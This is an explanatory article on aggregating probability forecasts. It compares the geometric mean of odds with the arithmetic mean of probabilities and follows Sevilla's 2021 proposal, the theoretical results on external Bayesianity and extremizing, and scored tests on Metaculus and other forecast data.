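# Averaging Forecasts: Geometric Mean of Odds or Arithmetic Mean of Probabilities

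## The two averages and Sevilla's proposal

Forecast aggregation, or opinion pooling, means turning several probabilities for one event into a single probability. The probabilities may come from experts, volunteers on a forecasting site or competing models. Most people take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but statisticians also have a method that takes the geometric mean of the odds. The two methods give nearly the same result for middling probabilities but can differ by a factor of ten or more for rare events. In September 2021 Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who later directed the research group Epoch, argued that the geometric mean of odds should be the default. He made the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about using evidence to do the most good.

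### Odds, log odds and the two rules

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1:9 and 50% is odds of 1:1. In symbols, $o = p/(1-p)$ and $p = o/(1+o)$. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about −2.2 at 10%, and about +2.2 at 90%. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A move from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point, but in log odds it is as large as the move from 50% to 91%. Much of the disagreement about pooling is over whether to measure the distance between forecasts in probabilities or in log odds.

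The arithmetic mean of probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling, is

$$p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pooling, multiplies the n odds and takes the n-th root,

$$o = (o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_n)^{1/n}$$

and then converts the result back to a probability. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, this is the same thing as averaging the log odds. For forecasts of 20% and 40% the two rules give 30% and 29%, which hardly anyone would lose sleep over.

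### Four estimates of nuclear war

Sevilla took his main example from Luisa Rodriguez, who used four figures to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in June 2019. The first was a base rate of about 1.4% a year, since states had used nuclear weapons in one war in 74 years. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.21% a year. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes implied a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. A group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave a 1% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by a state before 2021, or 0.40% a year.

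| Origin of the figure | Probability per year | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.40% | 1:70 | −4.25 |
| 2005 expert survey | 2.21% | 1:44 | −3.79 |
| 2008 expert survey | 0.39% | 1:255 | −5.54 |
| Superforecasters | 0.40% | 1:249 | −5.52 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 1.10% | 1:90 | −4.50 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.84% | 1:118 | −4.78 |

The four probabilities sum to 4.40%, so their arithmetic mean is 1.10%. For the geometric mean of odds, the fourth root of 70 × 44 × 255 × 249 is about 118. Odds of 1:118 are a probability of 1 in 119, or 0.84%. Averaging the last column over the four forecasts gives the same result.

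Rodriguez used the arithmetic mean. She noted that formal Bayesian updating would have been better but that she lacked the time for it. The choice between the two averages changed her answer by about a quarter of a percentage point, or the odds by a factor of 1.3. Neither average can fix the fact that the inputs do not all describe the same event, since one requires a million deaths and another requires a single death.

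### Why not average the probabilities geometrically?

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would be simpler than using odds, but the result depends on whether the question is about an event or its opposite. In an earlier post, *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla listed the two methods as separate candidates and said he had no good reason to prefer either. A commenter replied with an example in which Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 89.0%. Their probabilities for dry weather are 20% and 1%, which have a geometric mean of 4.5%. The two means add up to 93.5% instead of 100%, so the chance of rain comes out as 89.0% if the question is about rain and 95.5% if it is about dry weather.

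This happens whenever forecasters disagree. The geometric mean of a set of numbers is lower than their arithmetic mean unless the numbers are all equal. The arithmetic means for "yes" and "no" add up to 1, so the geometric means add up to less than 1. Dividing each geometric mean by their total fixes this and gives 95.2% for rain and 4.8% for no rain.

The normalized geometric mean of probabilities is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds. Alice's odds are 4:1 and Bob's are 99:1, so the geometric mean of their odds is √(4 × 99) ≈ 19.9, or a probability of 95.2%. The two methods agree because normalizing divides the geometric means of $p$ and $1-p$ by their sum, which leaves their ratio unchanged, and that ratio is the geometric mean of the odds $p/(1-p)$. Sevilla added a note to his post acknowledging that his two candidates were the same.

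In *Geometric Pooling*, the philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg define the pool for any number of outcomes. They take the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescale by dividing each mean by the sum of them all. The pool is defined only relative to a fixed list of outcomes, so combining snow and rain into one outcome before pooling may give a different answer from combining them afterwards. The definition also requires at least one outcome to which every forecaster gives a probability above zero. If one forecaster gives an event 0% and another gives it 100%, the pool is undefined, whereas the arithmetic mean is 50%.

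### The Brier score and the log score

To compare the accuracy of the two rules, we need a way to score forecasts against what happened. Let $q$ be the forecast probability of an event. The Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is $-\ln q$ if the event happened and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it did not. Lower is better for both scores, as in Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026). *Who has the best probabilities?*, by the mathematician Niall MacKay (2025), flips the signs so that higher is better.

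Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. MacKay explains that, under both scores, a group's average forecast scores better than its members do on average, which is a reason to pool forecasts. Forecasters are "calibrated" if the events to which they give a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

The Brier and log scores treat errors near 0 and 1 differently. Suppose a forecast differs from the true probability $p$ by a small amount $d$. By the formulas in MacKay, this error adds $d^2$ to the expected Brier score, whatever $p$ is. It adds about $d^2/(2p(1-p))$ to the expected log score, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1 and is about 25 times as large at 1% as at 50%. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an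 infinite log score.

A single outcome can settle little about which average is better, as the nuclear figures show. In a year without nuclear war, the log score is 0.011 for a forecast of 1.10% and 0.008 for the geometric figure of 0.84%, where lower is better. In a year with one, the scores are 4.51 and 4.78. The geometric figure's disadvantage in a year with war is therefore about a hundred times as large as its advantage in a year without one. In expectation, it is the better forecast only if the true yearly chance is below roughly 0.96%. Decades without nuclear war would barely help anyone tell whether the chance is that low, so a fair comparison of the rules needs a large number of resolved questions.

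### The argument of September 2021

In his post of 3 September, Sevilla gave three reasons for using the geometric mean of odds. The first was accuracy. He cited a 2014 study of geopolitical forecasts, led by Ville Satopää, in which averaged odds beat averaged probabilities. The second was external Bayesianity, which means that pooling forecasts and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. He ranked this below the data because the arithmetic mean also has attractive theoretical properties, though he acknowledged that he had only one study with direct evidence.

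His remaining reason was about extreme forecasts. Sevilla argued that if an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with privileged information thinks it very unlikely, it should matter whether the insider says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

| Insider's forecast | Arithmetic mean with 10% | Geometric mean of odds with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.01% | 0.33% |

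The arithmetic mean hardly moves, because with n forecasters it can never drop below the highest forecast divided by n (half the higher forecast when there are two). The geometric mean has no such floor. With two forecasters, dividing one person's odds by ten divides the pooled odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

The example assumes that the extreme forecaster knows more, which neither formula takes into account. Anyone who knew that would want to give the insider more weight under either rule. When a commenter raised this, Sevilla replied that the point stands for two equally good experts, since throwing away the information in an extreme forecast seems bad regardless. This is less obvious than the original example, because an expert who says 1 in 10,000 may have evidence or may just be overconfident, and the geometric mean treats the forecast the same way in both cases. Sevilla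 had allowed for noisy forecasts as a possible exception, but he thought such cases uncommon and somewhat contrived.

He concluded that the choice of rule would change the answer "not often, but often enough." He simulated 100,000 groups of ten forecasts, drawing the log odds from a normal distribution. When the forecasts lay mostly between 10% and 90%, the two rules typically differed by 0 to 3 percentage points. When they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap was typically 0 to 18 points. Both ranges are roughly symmetric around 50%, so these results don't cover a group whose forecasts are all near 1%. Percentage points are also a poor measure of differences between such low probabilities. In the nuclear example, the gap was only a quarter of a point, but it changed the odds by a third.

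Sevilla thought a gap that small would probably not matter in a cost-benefit analysis, because expected value is proportional to the probability, but could matter more if the pooled figure were the starting point for further updating. This seems fair for the nuclear figures, but it does not apply to the example of the insider who says 1 in 10,000. There the two pooled probabilities differ by a factor of 15, and so do any expected values computed from them.

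### How the advice changed

The September post drew many requests for something more nuanced than one rule for everything. On 6 October 2021 Sevilla published a flowchart, which he called his current best guess. The geometric mean of odds stayed as the default, with exceptions:

- If the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, as opposed to people's all-things-considered views, take the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.
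- If some forecasts are badly calibrated outliers, drop them and take the geometric mean of odds of the rest. If that is impossible, use a method that resists outliers, such as the median.
- If the forecasters are known to lean towards "yes", correct for it. He suggested the unscaled geometric mean of probabilities, which always comes out lower than the rescaled version.
- If the group's past pooled forecasts were underconfident, extremize, that is, push the result further from 50% by multiplying its log odds by a factor above 1.

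The correction for "yes" bias uses the inconsistent rule from the rain example because that rule is lopsided. Sevilla knew this and called the correction a hack. It had done well on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but it no longer had an advantage when he reran the test later, and he withdrew the suggestion. He also said that how forecasts are weighted, for instance by recency or the forecaster's record, seemed to matter much more than which average is used.

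His view of extremizing moved the most. In September he had offered 2.5 as a handy factor for underconfident experts while declining to recommend the practice outright, since anyone who picks the factor after seeing the outcomes may only be fitting noise. In October he advised readers to find out what factor would have worked on the same community's earlier questions. His third post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), followed on 29 December and tentatively made extremizing part of the default. What changed his mind was a theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that supplies a factor in advance, from nothing but the number of forecasters n:

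$$d = \frac{n\left(\sqrt{3n^2 - 3n + 1} - 2\right)}{n^2 - n - 1}$$

The extremizing factor $d$ is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, for large groups. If $m$ is the average of the log odds and $b$ is the log odds of some baseline, the extremized forecast has log odds $b + d(m - b)$. A baseline of 50% makes $b$ zero, which gives ordinary extremizing. Sevilla more hesitantly recommended using the historical share of questions that resolved "yes" as the baseline when that share is known and fairly stable.

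The baseline matters a lot for small probabilities. Sevilla did not run the formula on the nuclear figures, but with four forecasts the factor would be about 1.48. Measured from a baseline of 50%, it would move the pooled odds from 1:118 to about 1:1,200, or 0.08%, which is far below the lowest of the four estimates. Measured from a baseline of 1%, the same factor would give 0.77%.

Sevilla published Neyman's reservations alongside the recommendation. The theorem is about estimates of a quantity, and Sevilla was applying it to log odds by analogy. Neyman was unsure what a baseline means in that setting and thought the factor should ultimately come from data. Sevilla agreed that much depended on his own interpretation of the result and considered the question unsettled.

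In *Some research ideas in forecasting*, posted on 15 November 2022, he still started from a weighted sum of log odds, but was very uncertain about how to set the weights. He still pointed to Neyman's method as one way to use historical rates, but noted two limits. Neyman and Roughgarden had optimized for squared error, whereas forecasters usually prefer the log score, and they had considered only linear rules, which ignore how widely the forecasts are spread. He thought someone could derive a better rule by dropping those constraints.

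## What the theorems show

Sevilla's theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds was that it is externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling the forecasts and updating on shared evidence give the same result in either order. Suppose two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both then learn a fact that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's odds by 9, so the first expert moves from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%, and the second moves from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90%.

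| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 75% | 75% |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 79.4% | 70% |

The order of updating and averaging doesn't affect the geometric mean of odds, because multiplying everyone's odds by 9 also multiplies their geometric mean by 9. The arithmetic mean of probabilities gives a different answer for each order.

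Alex Mennen, who argued for the arithmetic mean in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objected that the evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the event will happen and 0.1 if it won't. The expert who said 10% expected to see it with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the expert who said 50% expected it with probability 0.5. Weighting the experts in proportion to these probabilities gives them weights of 26% and 74%. The weighted mean of their updated forecasts is then 79.4%, the same as averaging the forecasts first and then updating.

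The match is exact because the arithmetic mean is the belief of a Bayesian who thinks one of the two experts has the right model but doesn't know which. That Bayesian would learn by reweighting the experts. Reweighting breaks the match for the geometric rule, which would give 83.4% with the new weights instead of 75%. So external Bayesianity favours the geometric rule only if the evidence should not change the experts' weights.

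Other rules besides the geometric mean of odds are externally Bayesian, though people sometimes claim it is the only one. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call it only the most natural. For a yes/no event, the median of an odd number of forecasts also has the property, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the forecasts in the same order. Always taking the highest forecast has it too, though hardly anyone would recommend that rule. Extremizing from a fixed baseline of 50% loses the property, because it magnifies the new evidence along with the old.

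External Bayesianity also covers only evidence that every expert has seen, but much of the reason for pooling is that experts have seen different things. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias and toss it separately. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, they get the same result as updating on half their combined data. Suppose they start with every bias equally likely, and one gets 9 heads in 10 tosses while the other gets 5 in 10. The pool matches what they would believe after 7 heads in 10, which gives heads a 66.7% chance on the next toss. Updating on all 20 tosses would give 68.2%.

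But 66.7% is also the arithmetic mean of their forecasts for the next toss, 83.3% and 50%. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that this holds for a wide family of starting beliefs when both people have made the same number of tosses. The geometric mean of the odds for the next toss gives 69.1%, so neither average gives exactly the right answer.

### Outcomes that must add up to one

Mennen objected to averaging log odds mainly because it breaks the addition rule for probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. For any one event the odds are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, with a geometric mean of about 1:2.1, or 32.5%. The three pooled probabilities therefore add up to about 97.4%, whereas the arithmetic mean gives each event a third, for a total of 100%.

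Commenters replied that one can renormalize, as in the rain example. Mennen answered that the probability of A then depends on which other questions people ask. It is 32.5% if they ask only about A and 33.3% if they also ask about B and C. Renormalizing can raise the probability of A but never lower it, whatever the experts believe. The increase therefore can't be a response to evidence, because anyone who knew the other questions were coming should already have raised the probability.

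Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example where the other answers do seem to matter. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives the three beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another looks under the second bed, also sees nothing, and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Pooling geometrically over all three beds gives the third bed 94.6%, which is about what someone who had talked to both experts would believe. The arithmetic mean gives it 49.98%, and so does geometric pooling if the question is only whether the monster is under the third bed.

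This drawback comes with additivity. With more than two outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that leave a unanimous forecast unchanged and pool each outcome's probabilities without using those of the other outcomes. Such a rule can't use the clue about the beds. Mennen's objection is strongest when the list of outcomes is arbitrary, or when someone pools several related yes/no questions one at a time. It doesn't affect a single yes/no question, where the geometric rule's two probabilities always add up to 1.

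### A pooling rule for each score

Neyman and Roughgarden's 2021 paper ties the choice of average to the choice of score. For a yes/no event, let $g(p)$ be how much better a forecast of $p$ scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. Their quasi-arithmetic (QA) pool is the forecast $p^*$ for which

$$g(p^*) = \frac{g(p_1) + g(p_2) + \dots + g(p_n)}{n}$$

Under the Brier score, $g(p) = p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$, and averaging $2p-1$ amounts to averaging $p$, so the QA pool is the arithmetic mean. Under the log score, $g(p) = \ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is the log odds, so the QA pool is the geometric mean of odds.

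The main theorem compares a pooled forecast with the forecast of an expert picked at random. The QA pool has the largest guaranteed advantage over the random expert, and the advantage is the same whether or not the event happens. With forecasts of 10% and 50%, the reductions in average loss are:

| Pooled forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't |
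|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (arithmetic) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.294 | 0.043 |
| 25% (geometric) | −0.033 | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

If the event happens, the experts' Brier losses are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while the arithmetic mean's forecast of 30% loses 0.49, which confirms the first entry. The geometric rule's forecast of 25% does worse than a random expert in that case. Under the log score, both rules always beat a random expert, but the smaller of the arithmetic mean's two possible gains is less than half the geometric rule's gain.

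The theorem holds for any forecasts, including foolish ones, so it doesn't show which pooled forecast is closer to the truth. It does support choosing an averaging method that matches the scoring rule. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.1% are very different forecasts, as the log score implies, has a reason to average log odds.

The same pairing helps with choosing weights, which Sevilla thought mattered more than the choice of average. Neyman and Roughgarden show that standard methods can learn good weights from past results if the score is bounded, but the log score is unbounded. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, they describe an expert who assigns almost no probability to something that then happens. If that expert had half the weight, the pool's loss could be too large for any later success to make up. They recover a guarantee by assuming that every expert is calibrated, or close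 to it.

QA pooling is different from quantile averaging, which combines whole distributions for a quantity such as next year's inflation. If one forecaster's median is 2% and another's is 4%, the combined median is 3%, and every other percentile is averaged the same way. Linear pooling averages the probabilities forecasters give to each range of values, which usually produces a wider distribution. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that if the individual forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly, both methods tend to be underconfident. Quantile averaging is generally less underconfident, but it still isn't fully calibrated.

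### Experts who know different things

A pooled forecast should depend on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. In an example from Neyman's thesis, a coin could have any bias with equal probability. Two experts each see it land heads once and give heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. Both averages give 2/3, which is right if the experts saw the same toss, but the right answer is 3/4 if they saw different tosses. An expert's log odds are the prior log odds plus the strength of the expert's evidence. Averaging log odds therefore averages the evidence, and the argument for extremizing is that it may be better to add the evidence up.

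The right answer can be much further from the forecasts than that. In one version of an example by the philosopher Toby Ord, a dealer draws one card from a Jack, a Queen and a King, and two experts each give a 50% chance that it is the Queen. If both have learned only that it isn't the King, 50% is right. If one has learned that it isn't the King and the other that it isn't the Jack, the card must be the Queen, so the right answer is 100%. If the question were instead whether the card is *not* the Queen, the experts with the same information would again say 50%, but the right answer would be 0%. No formula that uses only the two forecasts can give all three answers.

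Both averages can be wrong even when the experts are known to be calibrated. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) describe two calibrated weather forecasters over three periods of equal length. The first gives rain a chance of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the second gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. These forecasts are calibrated only if it rains on two-thirds of the days in each of the first and third periods and never in the second. Yet both averages give rain a 1/3 chance in the second period.

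To prove anything useful, we therefore need an assumption about what the experts know. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, assume a form of diminishing returns that they call projective substitutes. Suppose one group of experts guesses another group's estimate. For any two groups, telling both what another expert knows must never increase the expected squared error of that guess. The card example violates this condition because the second clue reduces the expected error three times as much as the first.

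A rule's performance here is its improvement on the prior (the best estimate before hearing from any expert), as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' information. With $k$ experts, picking one at random guarantees a share of $1/k$. Averaging the estimates guarantees about $1.866/k$ for large $k$, and no rule can guarantee more than $2/k$ without the prior. If the prior is known, extremizing the average away from it guarantees about $2.598/k$.

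| Experts | Random expert | Average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 4 | 25% | 41% | 49% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

These are worst cases, so typical results could be much better. The extremizing factor comes from balancing two of them. Let $S$ be the average share that a single expert provides, and let $D$ be the expected variance among the estimates in the same units. Multiplying the average's distance from the prior by $d$ gives a share of

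$$2dS - d^2(S - D)$$

Diminishing returns mean that $S$ is at least $1/k$, and that experts who each know little must disagree. By Neyman and Roughgarden's lemma, $D$ is at least about $a/k - bS$ for large $k$, where $a$ is any positive number and $b = (2a-1)^2/4a$. Substituting this bound for $D$ and choosing $a$ and $d$ to give the best guarantee yields $a = \sqrt{3}/2$ and $d = \sqrt{3}$. The terms in $S$ then cancel, leaving $d^2a/k = 3\sqrt{3}/2k$, or about $2.598/k$. The value $d = \sqrt{3}$ is a compromise between what suits experts who each know little, whose evidence we should nearly add up, and what suits experts who each know a lot and whose knowledge overlaps.

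These results concern arithmetic means of real-valued estimates under squared loss. Neyman and Roughgarden's example is economic growth, with a historical average of 3% and three forecasts of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The forecasts average 1.33%, and extremizing by the factor for three experts, 1.42, moves this to 0.64%. A yes/no outcome is also a quantity, equal to 0 or 1, so the theorem, taken literally, supports extremizing the arithmetic mean of probabilities. But the formula can give impossible probabilities, such as −3.9% when the prior is 10% and a large group averages 2%.

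Sevilla applied the factor to log odds, which avoids probabilities below 0 or above 1, but the theorem doesn't cover log odds. Only scored forecasts can show whether the factor works there.

### Two experts and an all-knowing rival

The strongest theoretical result for log odds, from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, April 2026), applies to only two experts. The paper assumes that the experts' signals are conditionally independent, so one expert's evidence would not help predict the other's for someone who already knew whether the event would happen. It measures worst-case regret, the largest amount by which a rule's expected squared loss can exceed that of someone who knows everything the experts know and how to combine it.

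| Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0625 |
| Log odds with a weight of 0.517 on each expert | 0.0226 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.0225 |

Chen and colleagues found their rule's worst case by numerical search, but the arithmetic mean's figure is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and one expert knows the outcome while the other knows nothing. The first says 0% or 100% and the second says 50%, so the arithmetic mean is 25% or 75%, and its squared error is 0.0625 either way. Averaging log odds gives the same forecast as the expert who is certain, so its error is zero.

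Squared loss favours log odds here but favoured the arithmetic mean in the 2021 theorem because the benchmarks differ. The 2021 comparison was with a random expert, and the guarantee had to hold even if the confident expert was wrong. In that case the log-odds average has a loss of 1, a random expert has an average loss of 0.625, and the arithmetic mean has a loss of 0.5625. Chen and colleagues compare their rule with an all-knowing forecaster and assume that the experts reason correctly from their evidence, so an expert who is certain is never wrong. Anyone choosing between the two results has to judge how likely an extreme forecast is to be wrong.

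The weights add up to 1.034, so the extremizing factor is only about 1.03. This is surprisingly small, since independent evidence should add up. But the rule doesn't take the prior into account. In Mennen's example, two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If the prior was 50%, each has found 3:1 evidence against the event, and the right answer is 10%. If the prior was 10%, each has found 3:1 evidence for it, and the right answer is 50%. Pushing the pooled forecast further below 50% helps in the first case and hurts in the second.

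Chen and colleagues also consider experts whose evidence is about a hidden condition, such as a weather pattern that makes rain more likely without guaranteeing it. If the rule can't use the event's probability under each condition, the best weights rise to 0.585 each, a factor of 1.17, and worst-case regret rises to 0.0255, against a lower bound of 0.0234. Without any restriction on how the experts' evidence fits together, the best possible worst-case regret is 0.25, which anyone can achieve by always forecasting 50%.

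Conditional independence is a strong assumption for forecasters who read the same news, but averaging log odds can also do well when their evidence overlaps completely. A commenter on Mennen's post simulated forecasters who check the same changing situation at different random times. Those who check later know everything the earlier ones did and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and extremizing would have served no purpose because nobody had separate evidence to add. Mennen, who had written that averaging log odds was never the right thing to do, agreed that there were compelling reasons why it did better in this model.

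## What scored forecasts show

The theorems don't establish how much forecasters' evidence overlaps or how often their extreme forecasts are wrong. Only a group's past results can show this. When Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds in September 2021, he had evidence from one large test. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. According to Sevilla, the geometric mean of odds got a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremizing it improved the score further.

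The best amount of extremizing was much less clear. Sevilla put the best factor between 1.161 and 3.921. A factor of 1.161 turns a pooled forecast of 30% into 27%, while a factor of 3.921 turns it into 3.5%. The researchers chose the factor after seeing the outcomes, which Sevilla later called cheating. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar warn in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that ad hoc extremizing risks overfitting. They still expect some extremizing to help, because averages tend to be too close to 50% even when every forecaster is calibrated.

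### Trivia and football

An older experiment, reported in Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978), found no clear winner. Seaver recruited groups of four people who knew each other, mostly graduate students. Ten groups answered 100 trivia questions with two possible answers each, and each person gave a probability for the answer they thought more likely. They then answered 80 of the questions again after seeing or discussing one another's forecasts. Higher scores are better on Seaver's scale, unlike the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

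| Forecast | Score before discussion | Score after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average group member | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.562 | 0.577 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.570 | 0.557 |
| Product of likelihood ratios | 0.495 | 0.449 |

Seaver found no significant difference between the two averages. The geometric mean of odds scored slightly better before discussion and slightly worse afterwards. Discussion made people's forecasts more extreme and the pooled forecasts less well calibrated, which may be why the geometric mean, the more extreme of the two averages, no longer scored better.

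The method in the last row adds up the four people's evidence as if none of it overlapped, which here means extremizing the geometric mean by a factor of four. It scored slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, and worse still after the group members had shared what they knew.

The arithmetic mean performed best on forecasts from a contest about American football. In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, Reeves and Pennock used forecasts of National Football League games from 2004, which the contest scored with a quadratic rule like Brier's. For groups of every size, the arithmetic mean beat the geometric mean of the probabilities and every power mean of the odds, a family that includes the geometric mean of odds. Averaging odds did better only if one could identify the best players beforehand and pool just their forecasts.

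Overconfidence would explain both results. The average player scored well below zero, so many confident forecasts were probably mistakes. The arithmetic mean does better by giving those forecasts less influence. Among the best players, a confident forecast is more likely to reflect knowledge.

### The Metaculus questions

Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's September post, ran a much larger test on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Simon M pooled the forecasts once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts, as Metaculus does. Lower is better for both scores.

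| Rule | Brier, recency-weighted | Log, recency-weighted | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled geometric mean of probabilities | 0.114 | 0.368 | 0.128 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

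The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean on both scores, with or without the weights. Its log score was 0.370, which a forecaster would match by giving a probability of 69.1% to the actual outcome of every question. The arithmetic mean's log score was 0.392, which is equivalent to giving 67.6%.

Recency weighting made a bigger difference. Without it, the geometric rule's log score corresponds to only 66.4%, worse than the recency-weighted arithmetic mean. This isn't surprising, since equal weights count a forecast from months ago as much as one from yesterday. Metaculus's proprietary forecast, which also accounted for forecasters' track records, scored 0.110 and 0.359. But it was available for only 722 of the questions, and Simon M noted that it had done less well more recently.

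Simon M later reran the comparison on the 330 most recent questions. The geometric mean of odds had a log score of 0.290, the median 0.294 and the arithmetic mean 0.310. The median now scored almost as well as the geometric mean. The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means narrowed from 0.006 to 0.004 in Brier score, but barely narrowed in log score.

The unscaled geometric mean of probabilities ranked first because of how people word questions on Metaculus. A typical question asks whether some interesting event will happen, and forecasters tended to overestimate the chance that it would. The unscaled mean is lower than the geometric mean of odds, which partly corrected this error. Sevilla checked this explanation by reversing every question, so that "yes" became "no" and each forecast of $p$ became $1-p$. The reversal doesn't change the other rules' scores, but it made the unscaled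 mean's scores much worse. The unscaled mean's original lead over the geometric mean of odds was at most 0.002, and it disappeared in Sevilla's later rerun.

### The dispute over extremizing

On Metaculus, Sevilla's factor of 2.5 slightly improved the recency-weighted Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. That factor turns a pooled forecast of 10% into 0.4%, which gives a much worse log score if the event happens. Neyman suggested trying a smaller factor. With a factor of 1.5, the extremized forecast scored better than the other rules on recent questions, and Sevilla wrote that this had restored his faith in extremizing.

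Simon M thought this was the wrong lesson to draw. Unless a group is perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its past forecasts, but that is little evidence that the same factor will improve its future ones. By Metaculus's measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but has been only 4% underconfident since, so a factor that corrected the old forecasts could make the new ones worse. Simon M also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's forecasts, as they can on Metaculus, because they have less separate evidence to combine.

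Sevilla replied that a community's confidence should change gradually, so the last 100 questions should be a fair guide to the next 100. When pressed, he gave about a 70% chance that a factor tuned this way would beat the plain geometric mean. Simon M then tested the idea, using only the previous 100 questions to choose each factor. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the tuned forecast scored so slightly better that Simon M called the two indistinguishable and offered to bet against Sevilla at his 70% odds. This test is better evidence about future questions than any result for a factor chosen after seeing the answers.

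Neyman's formula avoids the problem because it calculates a factor from the number of forecasters alone. In December 2021, Sevilla tested it on 899 Metaculus questions, again giving more weight to recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman's factor, measured from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Geometric mean of odds, best factor (1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman's factor, measured from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
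| Arithmetic mean, best factor (1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |

With 50% as the baseline, Neyman's factor did almost exactly as well as the best factor Sevilla found using the known outcomes. This is decent evidence for the formula, although the theorem behind it does not cover log odds. It is weaker evidence about future questions, because the 899 questions include the early ones, on which the community was underconfident and almost any moderate factor would have helped.

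The best result came from extremizing away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes". Nobody could have known that figure when making the forecasts. Sevilla acknowledged that using it was "in a sense cheating", but he found weak evidence that the share had been fairly stable over time. If so, earlier questions would have given a similar baseline.

The reason the lower baseline helped so much is unclear. With 78 forecasters the factor is about 1.72, so moving the baseline from 50% to 36% adds about 0.41 to the log odds of every pooled forecast. A pool of 50% becomes 60%. This shift is upward, whereas a downward nudge had helped in Simon M's test. One possible explanation is that most pooled forecasts were below 50%, so extremizing from 50% pushed many of them too low, and the new baseline partly corrected this.

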